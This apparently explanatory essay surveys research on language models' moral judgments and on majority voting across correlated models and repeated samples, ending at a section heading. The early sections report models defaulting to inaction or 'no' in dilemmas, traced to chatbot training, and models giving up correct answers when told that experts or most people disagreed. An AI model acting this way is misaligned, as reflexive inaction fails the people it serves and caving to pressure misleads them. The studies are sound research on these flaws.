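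All this depends on whether the two questions are really equivalent. They clearly are when only the labels differ, since no moral theory makes the right answer depend on what the options are called. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". Sauter and Schirmer made a different kind of change, such as replacing strangers in danger with the decision-maker's own family in some scenarios. Such changes typically made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break a moral rule. That doesn't prove an error, because family ties may matter morally, and the people in their survey shifted by 12 points after the same kind of change.

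*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with people. The first study used a representative sample of 285 Americans and 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing, and nine set self-interest against the common good. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually recommended doing nothing, and did so more often than people. Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting.

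Two more studies, with 474 and 491 people, confirmed the result and found that most of the models also favoured the word "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. It is contradictory to answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call to help and when asked whether to stay on it rather than help.

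For dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the researchers asked whether a person would be in the wrong for doing something, and whether they would be in the wrong for not doing it. According to 404 Media, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models. The larger gap in models can't be explained by the fact that answering "no" to both questions is consistent when either choice is permissible, because this is equally true for people.

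Questions about helping others produced an even larger effect. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The chat version of Llama 3.1 showed both strongly, but the version without that training did not, and neither did a version that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. This evidence comes from one family of models, but most developers train their chatbots in broadly similar ways.

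In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) measured omission bias on a larger scale. They started from the 680 ambiguous scenarios in the 2023 test and wrote two versions of each, with the same two possible outcomes. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer, which is injured and suffering. In the first version, the model must decide whether to tell a waiting friend to kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the model must decide whether to stop the friend. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets it die quickly in the second.

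The researchers kept 218 scenarios and tested eight models. The last column of this table applies the limit $1 - d/2$ to their results:

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% | 73% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% | 76% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% | 82% |
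| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% | 86% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% | 92% |

In each of the three families with two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias, so the strongest current models may do better than these. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least omission bias, but it often made the opposite mistake of intervening in both versions. The researchers also chose scenarios likely to be hard for the models. They had a model answer each scenario according to five moral theories, and kept the ones where at least two theories consistently favoured opposite outcomes. Averaged over the eight models, omission bias was about 30% on these scenarios and about 17% on a random sample from the full set.

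A double "no" also isn't always a mistake. Someone who believes it is wrong to interfere with what another person has already decided to do would see a moral difference between the two versions of the deer scenario. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their outcomes, has to call a double "no" an error. The limits in the table therefore hold only if it makes no moral difference which outcome would happen by default. Some evidence suggests that the models weren't following a principle of non-interference. When Lee and colleagues had them state a general moral principle before answering, omission bias fell on average and consistency rose. A model that held a principle of non-interference should have stated it and kept answering "no".

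In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested whether models keep their correct answers under pressure. They gave nine models 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two options. They then repeated the questions with a note that experts, or most other respondents, had chosen a particular option. The note gave no reasons and named the correct option in half the trials and the wrong one in the other half. They also varied the note's strength and the instructions, collecting 972,000 responses.

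On factual questions, a strongly worded note led the models to correct 40.2% of their wrong answers and to abandon 31.8% of their right ones. The ratio of the first rate to the second, averaged over the models, was 1.58. On moral questions, the rates were 36.8% and 37.1%, with an average ratio of 1.04. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer raised both moral rates to about 51%. Telling the models not to follow outside consensus without evidence lowered both to about 17%.

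Kim and Flanigan conclude that models give way on moral questions whether they are pushed towards the right answer or the wrong one. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. An answer counts as right if it matches the label in ETHICS, a collection of moral test questions, and before any pressure the models matched those labels only 50.3% of the time. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, pressure towards a label and pressure away from it will have the same effect. The instability itself is harder to dismiss, because more than a third of the moral answers changed in response to a note that gave no argument. Each time, at least one of the two answers must be wrong.

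At 50.3%, the models matched the labels about as often as a coin would. All nine, from a very small Llama model to GPT-4o, scored between 47.9% and 53.4% on the moral questions, although their factual scores ranged from 53% to 85%. But they weren't guessing independently. Kim and Flanigan's counts imply that at least seven of the nine gave the same answer to 1,349 of the 2,000 moral questions, whereas nine coins would agree that closely on only about 360. On those 1,349 questions, the models' answers matched the label 51% of the time.

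The models must therefore have agreed on something almost unrelated to the labels, possibly the option letter. The researchers made A the correct option on half the questions and B on the other half, so models that all leaned towards A would agree and still score about 50%. Rewriting the questions with two options may also have removed details that the labels depended on. If either explanation is right, the score reflects the format of the test more than the models' moral competence.

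## What do shared errors do to a majority vote?

The nine models in Kim and Flanigan's test had no contact with each other, yet at least seven of them agreed on two thirds of the moral questions. Voters who never communicate can still make the same errors, because the same things influence them. Adding more votes then removes only the errors that voters don't share.

### Common causes

Dietrich and Spiekermann explain such agreement with a principle from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. If two events coincide more often than chance would produce, and neither affects the other, then something else affects both. Once we hold that common cause fixed, the events are independent.

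In their example of economists forecasting a recession, one common cause is misleading evidence about the banks. Another is a theoretical assumption they all use to interpret the evidence, such as that the prices of certain credit default swaps (contracts that insure against default) are only weakly correlated. A common cause doesn't have to carry any information about the right answer. Even the weather could be one, if it gives all the economists a headache.

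Language models' answers have common causes of all these kinds. Nine models asked about the nurse have probably learned from many of the same discussions of medical privacy. Their developers trained them by similar methods, which may have given them similar habits, such as the preference for inaction that Cheung and colleagues found. The prompt, like the weather, can be a common cause, because its wording can nudge all nine models towards "unacceptable" even if they have no training text in common.

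Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that voters in courtrooms and many expert panels share the same body of evidence. Suppose that evidence points to the wrong verdict in 10% of trials. Jurors who interpret it well will be wrong together in those trials, and adding a thousand more who read the same file won't make the group more reliable than the evidence.

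### Independent on each question, correlated across them

The error correlation, *r*, measures how much more often two voters err on the same question than chance would produce. If each voter is right with probability *p*, the probability that both are wrong is

$$(1-p)^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

With *p* = 0.8, two independent voters are both wrong on 4% of questions. If *r* is 0.37, both are wrong on about 10%, and if *r* is 1, both are wrong on 20%, because they always err together.

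Repeated samples from one model are independent on any particular question, as Sasahara and colleagues pointed out, but they are correlated across a set of questions. If the first sample is wrong on a randomly drawn question, that question is probably hard for the model, so the second sample is more likely to be wrong too.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's example with competence of 0.99 on half of all problems and 0.49 on the other half shows how large this effect can be. A single voter is wrong 26% of the time. If errors were independent across problems, two voters would both be wrong on 6.8% of them. In fact both are wrong on 13%, nearly all of them hard problems, which gives an error correlation of about 0.32. In general, when all voters have the same competence on any given question and vote independently on it,

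$$r = \frac{\text{variance of per-question competence}}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

where $\bar p$ is average competence. For the two invented models in the previous section, *r* is 0.23 for model A and 0.47 for model B.

The same reasoning applies to a panel at temperature 0. Each model then always gives the same answer to a given question, so the models' errors on that question don't vary and can't be correlated. Any correlation a researcher reports for such a panel comes from comparing the models' errors across a test. It therefore depends on the test as well as the models, and adding trick questions could raise it without changing the models.

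Kohli found that separating hard questions from easy ones explained little of the correlation in a panel of nine models. The study measured difficulty by the level of disagreement among 100 people. The panel's accuracy was 72%, about 22 percentage points lower than a simulation of independent voters predicted. Sorting the questions into three levels of difficulty explained only 6.8% of that gap, and sorting them into ten levels explained 13.5%. So the questions that mislead the models together are mostly not the ones that divide people, and a developer can't reliably find them by asking which questions people consider hard.

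### The effective number of votes

With *k* independent voters, the share of correct votes has a variance of $p(1-p)/k$, so it becomes steadier as the group grows. Correlation multiplies this variance by $1+(k-1)r$. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would give the same variance:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

The average error correlation among the 36 pairs of models in Kohli's panel was 0.391. Nine voters with that correlation count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more voters with the same average correlation brings the effective number closer to 1/0.391, so it can never exceed about 2.6.

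| Voters | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.391 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 25 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 10.0 | 2.6 | 1.25 |

Other panels have given higher and lower figures. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) counted as 3.51 independent votes. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily advice from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on whether to buy or sell large American stocks. All three usually recommended buying, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so they counted as 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% expected from three independent voters of the same accuracy.

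The effective number measures how steady the vote share is, not how often the majority is right. A simple model of influence shows the difference. Each voter copies the answer of a non-voting opinion leader with probability π and otherwise relies on their own judgment. Karge (2026) proves in *Bridging Dependence* that if the leader and the voters are equally competent, the correlation between any two votes is π².

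Suppose the leader and the voters are each right 80% of the time, and each voter copies the leader with probability π = 0.3. The correlation between votes is then 0.09, so the effective number of independent voters can't exceed about 11. But even when the leader is wrong, each voter is right with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the majority of a large enough group is almost always right. If π rises to 0.5, the correlation is 0.25, and each voter is right only 40% of the time when the leader is wrong. The majority of a very large group is then almost always wrong when the leader is, which is 20% of the time, so it does no better than one voter. The threshold is π = 0.375, where each voter is right exactly half the time when the leader is wrong.

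### The error floor

To estimate accuracy, we need to assume something about how the errors are shared. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a one-factor model, which banks also use to estimate how many loans will default together. Every voter has a hidden score on every question:

$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i$$

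The common factor, *W*, has the same value for all voters on a given question, and we can think of it as how misleading the question is. The other term, $\varepsilon_i$, is specific to voter *i*. Both are random draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The latent correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two voters' hidden scores.

A voter answers correctly if its score is no higher than $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the value that a standard normal draw falls below with probability *p*. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.8)$ is about 0.84, because 80% of draws fall below 0.84. This cutoff makes each voter right with probability *p*.

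In a very large group, half of the voters have a positive $\varepsilon_i$ and half have a negative one. The middle voter's score is therefore $\sqrt{\rho}\,W$, and the majority is wrong whenever this exceeds the cutoff. The probability of that is the error floor:

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

With *p* = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, we divide 0.84 by 0.77 to get 1.09, and Φ(−1.09) is about 0.14. A single voter is wrong 20% of the time, and a majority vote is still wrong about 14% of the time, however many voters join. Nine voters are enough for most of this small gain. The error rate is about 17% with three voters and 15% with nine, whereas independent voters would reach 10% and 2%.

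The floor depends on both competence and correlation:

| Latent correlation | One voter wrong 40% of the time | One voter wrong 20% of the time | One voter wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 29% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 0.4 | 34% | 9% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 37% | 14% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 39% | 17% | 8% |

When individual voters are often wrong, a majority vote improves accuracy only a little, even if the correlation between their errors is low. At a latent correlation of 0.2, a majority vote in a very large group removes 85% of the errors if each voter is wrong 20% of the time, but less than a third if each is wrong 40% of the time.

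The floor is also a special case of the limit in Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem, because each value of *W* gives the voters a different competence. The one-factor model adds an assumption about how common each level of competence is.

Counting the votes differently doesn't help in this model. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) derives the same floor for the best possible rule, which uses the voters' exact accuracy and correlation. The derivation assumes that all voters are equally accurate and equally correlated, and that both answers are equally likely to be correct.

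*r* is the correlation between voters' records of right and wrong answers, while ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine those answers in the model. Turning a score into "right" or "wrong" discards information, so *r* is lower than ρ. When ρ is 0.6, *r* is about 0.41 for voters who are right half the time and 0.37 for voters who are right 80% of the time. Researchers can't observe the scores, so they estimate ρ by finding the value that would produce the observed number of joint errors. They call this estimate the tetrachoric correlation.

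Using the wrong correlation can cause large errors. If we put a latent correlation of 0.6 into the formula for the effective number of votes, nine voters count as 1.6 instead of 2.3. Chen (2026) describes making the opposite mistake in an earlier version of the analysis in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* On a set of mathematics problems, *r* averaged 0.53 across 67 models. Using this as the latent correlation, Chen predicted that all the models would fail together on 0.16% of problems. With the correct latent correlation of 0.78, the prediction was 2.1%, about 13 times as high.

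### Measured correlations in 28 models

Li and Hai estimated latent correlations from the votes of 28 models. Twenty were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from ten families. The other eight were models reached through online services, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The models had to answer "approve" or "reject" on 1,557 items from four tasks:

- checking whether a piece of evidence supported a claim or refuted it (400 items)
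- checking solutions to school mathematics problems, half of which contained a planted arithmetic error (400)
- reviewing short computer programs, 157 of which had an alteration that made them fail a test (357)
- judging whether an answer to a question was true or a plausible misconception (400)

Every model voted on every item once at temperature 0 and three times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 174,384 votes. The models gave their verdicts without reasoning first.

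The median latent correlation between samples from one model was 1.00, and the mean was 0.84. A median of 1.00 means that a typical model was almost certain to be right on some items and almost certain to be wrong on others. Another sample therefore nearly always repeated the first, even if the samples were independent, so taking the majority of three samples from the same model made almost no difference.

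Between open-weight models from different families, the average correlation was 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that deserved rejection. Most estimates for individual pairs were between 0.24 and 0.85. If each voter is right 80% of the time, correlations in that range give error floors from about 4% to 18%. The choice of models for the panel therefore matters a great deal, even if their average correlation is high.

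The models from online services weren't clearly more independent. On items that deserved rejection, their average latent correlation was 0.78 for misconceptions (from only ten pairs) and 0.90 for fact-checking (from only three). Asking for reasoning before the verdict lowered the estimated correlations among a group of eleven open-weight models by 0.13 to 0.36 across all four tasks, but had no clear effect on the online models.

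Larger committees performed much as we would expect from the error floor. Li and Hai drew 500 random committees and enlarged each from 3 to 25 models. The average loss, which combines wrong approvals and wrong rejections, fell from 0.245 to 0.194 in fact-checking, from 0.527 to 0.458 in code review and from 0.522 to 0.467 on misconceptions. In mathematics it rose from 0.895 to 0.921. Extra voters help only if they are competent, and many of the small models did little better than chance at spotting the planted errors.

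The one-factor model is a simplification, but it predicts fairly well. Li and Hai estimated its parameters on half of the items and used them to predict the losses of committees on the other half. The predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in losses, compared with 84% for predictions that assumed independence. Allowing a separate correlation for each pair of models raised the figure to 97%.

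The correlations are less certain than you would expect from the number of votes. Li and Hai left out pairs in which a model approved or rejected nearly everything, because the method can't produce a stable estimate for them. None of the four tasks involves moral judgment. The task about misconceptions is perhaps the closest, since a model can get it wrong by repeating what many people believe.

### When correlation does no harm

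The majority in a large group can still be right when voters share errors. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) proves that a large group almost certainly finds the correct answer if the average covariance between voters shrinks towards zero as the group grows. For voters with the same competence $p$ and correlation $r$, covariance is $r\,p(1-p)$. Krishna Ladha had proved a version of this result in 1992, in which Condorcet's conclusion holds if average covariance is small enough. Pivato's theorem also covers other voting rules, including plurality voting.

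Suppose a town has 1,000 people in households of five. Everyone in a household votes the same way, but different households vote independently. Each person's vote is perfectly correlated with 4 others and uncorrelated with the remaining 995, so the average correlation is only 0.004. The town has 200 effective votes. If it grows to 10,000 people in households of the same size, it has 2,000. The correlation within each household is as strong as before, but it affects a smaller share of all pairs of voters.

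Pivato shows that social networks can meet this condition if people don't have too many connections. The condition can also hold when people discuss the question before voting, as long as no individual has too much influence on the others.

Adding more language models is different because a new model tends to share errors with all the models already on the panel, not just a few similar ones. If the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.4, the average correlation is 0.4 whether the panel has nine models or nine thousand. To bring the average towards zero, a developer would have to keep finding models whose errors are almost unrelated to those of nearly every earlier model.

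Li and Hai's results suggest that choosing models from different companies doesn't reduce shared errors. On items that deserved rejection, open-weight models from the same family had an average latent correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.60 for models from different families. After adjusting for ability and task, Li and Hai found no clear difference between the two groups.

Pivato's condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example with an opinion leader and π = 0.3, the average covariance never shrinks, yet the majority vote of a very large group is almost always right. A constant correlation therefore doesn't prove an error floor. The floor appears when the common cause is strong enough to push competence below one half on some questions.

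### The chance that every voter fails

Error correlation describes pairs of voters, so it doesn't determine how often three or more voters are all wrong together. Chen proves that two panels can match in the accuracy of every model and the correlation of every pair, yet differ in how often all the models are wrong.

We can compare three ways voters might share errors. In all three, each voter is right 80% of the time and every pair has an error correlation of 0.37. The first is the one-factor model with a latent correlation of 0.6. In the second, each voter copies an equally competent opinion leader about 61% of the time. In the third, a common shock makes every voter wrong on 8.5% of questions, and on the rest each voter is independently wrong 12.6% of the time.

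| How voters share errors | Majority of nine wrong | Majority of a very large group wrong | All nine wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent voters, for comparison | 2% | 0% | 0.00005% |
| One-factor model | 15% | 14% | 1.9% |
| Opinion leader | 18% | 20% | 0.7% |
| Common shock | 9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

The last three rows have the same effective number of votes, about 2.3 for nine voters. But compared with a common shock, an opinion leader makes a very large group wrong more than twice as often, and makes nine voters all wrong only about a twelfth as often. Someone who knew only the accuracy and the pairwise correlation couldn't tell which of these panels they had.

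Chen's measurements suggest that real AI models have something like a common shock in addition to their ordinary correlation. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, about two and a half times the 2.1% that the one-factor statistical model predicted. A more detailed statistical model, with a separate correlation for every pair of AI models, predicted only 2.3%. There was no discrepancy with two AI models, but one appeared and grew as Chen added more. The size of the discrepancy is uncertain because 17 problems is a small number, but Chen found a similar pattern on harder mathematics problems and in programming.

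Shared errors also limit the accuracy of any rule that selects one of the models' answers, including a majority vote. If all the models are wrong on the same 5.2% of problems, no such rule can be right on more than 94.8%.

The question format also affects this rate. Chen gave 52 models graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers, and at least one model was right on each of the 130 questions that all of them answered. When the models had to write their own answers to 79 of the questions, all of them failed on 10. With options to choose from, some model in a large and varied pool will usually pick the right one, even if only by luck.

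The models on a panel may all be wrong together even on a moral question with only two options. Having few options makes it more likely that at least one model guesses correctly by luck, but a smaller panel has fewer chances of this. Kohli's nine models chose among three options, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If the models had erred independently at the same rates, the expected number would be less than one.

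Joint failure is hardest to notice when there are only two options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that if all the models are wrong in different ways, their disagreement reveals the problem. But if the only answers are "acceptable" and "unacceptable", nine wrong models always agree, and their verdict looks the same as a unanimous correct one.

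## What does voting over many samples from one model correct?

Suppose a developer asks one model about the nurse 1,000 times in the same words. If the model answers "unacceptable" with probability 0.8, about 800 of the answers will be "unacceptable" and about 200 "acceptable". A majority vote then returns "unacceptable", even if "acceptable" is correct.

### Convergence to the modal verdict

A model's modal verdict on a prompt is the one it is most likely to give. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that a vote over more and more independent samples converges to this verdict, even if it is wrong.

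*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound on how many samples this takes. Let γ be the gap in probability between the most likely answer and the runner-up. With *K* samples and *N* possible answers, the vote returns the modal answer with a probability of at least

$$1-(N-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

In the nurse example the gap is 0.6, so a majority vote over 20 samples finds the modal verdict at least 97% of the time. If the model says "unacceptable" with probability 0.55, the gap is 0.1, and the bound requires about 600 samples to guarantee a 95% success rate, though an exact binomial calculation shows that about 270 are enough. The formula doesn't depend on which verdict is correct, so the vote settles on a wrong modal verdict just as quickly as on a right one.

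Voting removes the sampling noise that makes single answers differ from the model's most common verdict, but it does not correct any bias in that verdict. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls this kind of vote a "mode amplifier". On 6.6% of the problems in its tests, the model produced the correct answer at least once, but a more frequent wrong answer won the vote.

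If the model must answer in one word, without reasoning first, a single request at temperature 0 returns its most likely verdict, and 1,000 samples at a higher temperature only estimate the same verdict. Voting is more useful when the model reasons before it answers, because many lines of reasoning can end in the same verdict, and the single most likely line may not end in the most likely verdict. The method that Wang and colleagues introduced adds up the votes from all these lines.

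Voting over many samples from one model can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) compared voting with single answers at temperature 0 in 12 experiments on small models solving mathematics problems. Voting turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of the prompts, and in one experiment it lowered overall accuracy.

### Why voting worked in mathematics

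Voting helped so much in mathematics because wrong answers there scatter over many numbers, which they can't do on a two-option moral question. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time, and its errors fall evenly on 12 different wrong numbers. Among 21 samples we would expect about eight correct answers and about one of each wrong number, so the correct answer almost always gets the most votes. If the same model is right 40% of the time on a two-option question, a majority of 21 samples is right only 17% of the time. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) makes the point that to work out the benefit of voting, we need to know which responses agree with each other as well as how many are correct.

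In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples from three versions of GPT-4.1, collected by 53 participants in a graduate course, with 50 samples per question. On AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the full-size model gave its most common answer in 46% of samples on average. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the figure was 89%. We would expect this pattern if errors are less spread out when there are fewer options, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

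Agreement on GPQA was high, but when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority was still wrong 48% of the time. On several questions, every participant who ran them got the same wrong answer in all 50 samples, even though the participants had written their own prompts. Scattered errors don't guarantee a correct vote either, because the right answer still has to recur. GPT-4.1's majority was right on only 17% of the AIME entries.

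The gains in mathematics and similar tasks have also become smaller. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that newer models gain little after the first few samples and sometimes lose accuracy with many samples. In the main comparison in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), a vote over eight samples improved accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for models trained to reason at length and by 3.5 points for other models. Voting removed roughly a quarter of the errors in both groups, but the reasoning models had fewer errors to remove because they were already right about 95% of the time.

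*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested whether a few samples could show in advance which questions voting would get wrong. It studied hard science problems on which a vote over 64 samples from a small model was less accurate than a single answer from that model. Neither the level of agreement among the few samples nor the model's uncertainty about each token identified these problems.

### How much noise is there to remove?

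A vote over one model's samples can change the verdict only if those samples sometimes differ. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured how often they do. They collected 2,939 dilemmas posted in early 2025 on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models each judged every original dilemma three times at temperature 0.4, assigning the fault to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or giving no verdict.

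The three verdicts differed in 3.9% of cases for GPT-4.1 and 13.4% for DeepSeek V3, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5 72B in between. When the verdicts split two to one, only one of the three differs from the majority, so a three-way vote would change about 1.3% of GPT-4.1's single verdicts and 4.5% of DeepSeek's. A higher temperature would produce more noise for the vote to remove.

The researchers then had another model rewrite the dilemmas without changing the underlying conflict. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Point-of-view edits retold the story in plain first-person or third-person prose, without the forum's jargon. In a separate test, the researchers kept the story unchanged and asked for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it.

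| Model | Three identical requests disagree | Surface edit changes the verdict | Point of view changes the verdict | Explanation first changes the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% |
| Average | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.8% |

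Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have no more effect than repeating the request. But the two columns aren't quite comparable, because the verdicts from three requests have more chances to disagree than one new verdict has to differ from an earlier majority. Surface edits therefore probably had a small effect of their own. The effect of point of view is much too large to be noise. Of all the changes in verdict that the rewritten stories produced, 58% reversed the judgment of whether the narrator was to blame.

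One narrator had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, because caffeine often made her anxious. Three of the four models said that no one was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question, which asked whether he was in the wrong, with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four blamed him. Sampling a model more times on either version would give a more reliable estimate of its most common verdict on that version, but it couldn't show that the verdict depended on the last sentence.

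The prompt's format may affect verdicts less in ordinary use than it did in the study. Across 1,200 original and rewritten dilemmas, verdicts from three structured formats agreed only 67.6% of the time. But the researchers chose equal numbers of four kinds of verdict for this sample, which gave extra weight to the least stable ones, such as "no one at fault". Blaming the other party is the most stable verdict and makes up over half of ordinary cases. The point-of-view result is also harder to interpret, because the instructions to the models changed along with the story.

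Variation between repeated samples partly predicts whether rewriting a dilemma will change a model's verdict. Verdicts that varied between samples were about twice as likely to change when the researchers rewrote the dilemma. But even when a model's verdict hardly ever varied, the estimated chance of a change was 15% to 25%. Reasoning models weren't clearly more stable, since changes of format altered 19.4% of their verdicts.

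### Three biases in a yes-no question

The preference for "no" that Cheung and colleagues found could come from a bias toward the word itself, toward whichever option comes last, or toward rejecting what the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these explanations with 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, most of them tested at several reasoning settings. The main results cover 18 dilemmas common to all the models. Every trial was a new conversation at temperature 1.

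Huang asked each question with "approve" and with "oppose", and put "yes" before "no" in half of the prompts. This separates the effect of an answer's position from the effect of its wording. In other prompts the models answered "A" or "B", with "A" meaning yes in half of them and no in the other half. This makes it possible to detect a preference for affirming the question, whichever word or letter expresses it.

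| Model, without reasoning | Word effect | Position effect | Verdict effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The word effect of −0.70 means that Sonnet 4.5 was 70 percentage points less likely to endorse a course of action when endorsing it required "yes" than when it required "no". The model also favoured the option that came last, so the gap was 91 points when "no" came last and 49 when "yes" did. These figures are less certain than you would expect from the number of trials, because the main analysis could use only 43% of the planned sets of Sonnet's yes-no answers.

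When GPT-5.6 Luna answered with letters, it affirmed the question about 71% of the time, although it would pass an ordinary test for yes-no bias. A model with no preference for yes would affirm half the questions on average, because half ask about approving and half about opposing. Swapping the letters or their order doesn't remove the preference, since some letter always stands for yes.

The size of each effect depends on how the researcher reverses the question. When Huang rewrote the whole question to propose the opposite course, instead of changing "approve" to "oppose", Luna's verdict effect fell from 0.42 to 0.13 and was no longer clearly different from zero, but a word effect of −0.29 appeared. Reasoning reduced only some of the biases. It shrank Sonnet 4.5's 91-point gap by 70 points, but Luna still had a verdict effect of 0.22 at its highest reasoning setting. So a developer can't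 measure a model's bias once and subtract it from every later result.

Repeating the same prompt does little to reduce these effects. Huang also had the models rate the acceptability of each course of action on numerical scales, using 24 wordings. For the typical model, sampling noise accounted for only 9.8% of the variation between wordings, and the wordings accounted for the rest. When Huang repeated a rating question, the model gave identical ratings in 40% of cases, even at temperature 1.

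### A thousand samples of one wording

Wording matters most when a model is nearly undecided. Huang describes this with a formula for the probability that the model endorses a course:

$$p_{\pm}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta\pm m)/s}}$$

Here θ is the model's stance, which Huang estimated from the numerical ratings. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means the model favours breaking a moral rule to get a better outcome. The word effect adds *m* to the stance when "yes" endorses the course and subtracts *m* when "no" does. The parameter *s* determines how gradually the verdict changes with the stance.

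For Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, *m* is −0.416 and *s* is 0.375. In a dilemma about assisted suicide, its ratings gave a stance of 0.20, mild support for the course that breaks the rule. According to the formula, Haiku endorses that course 36% of the time when endorsing it means saying "yes", and 84% when it means saying "no".

If a developer asks Haiku 1,000 times whether it approves of the course, about 640 answers will be "no", and the developer will record that Haiku is against it. If the developer instead asks whether Haiku opposes the course, about 840 answers will be "no", and the developer will record that Haiku is in favour. Each majority is so large that another 1,000 samples would almost certainly produce the same one.

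Asking both questions equally often fixes this. The average of the two probabilities is 60%, so a large balanced vote favours the course, in line with Haiku's ratings. Under the formula, the average is above one half whenever θ is positive and below it whenever θ is negative, so a balanced vote converges to the side that the model's stance favours. This assumes, as Huang does, that the word effect shifts the stance equally far in both directions.

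Balancing the wording doesn't correct the model's stance. In a dilemma based on events in Rwanda, Haiku's stance was −0.72. Haiku endorsed the course that breaks the rule 5% of the time when that meant answering "yes" and 31% of the time when it meant answering "no". A vote over many samples therefore rejects that course under either wording, and so does a balanced vote, so neither would reveal the error if Haiku is wrong about this case.

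Another way to avoid these biases is to have the model state its decision in its own words and have a second model classify it. In Huang's tests, two classifiers from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the answers, and the results closely matched the numerical ratings. The first model still has to be told to decide. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models an original Reddit post with no instructions, 21% of the responses contained no verdict.

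### When averaging creates a ranking

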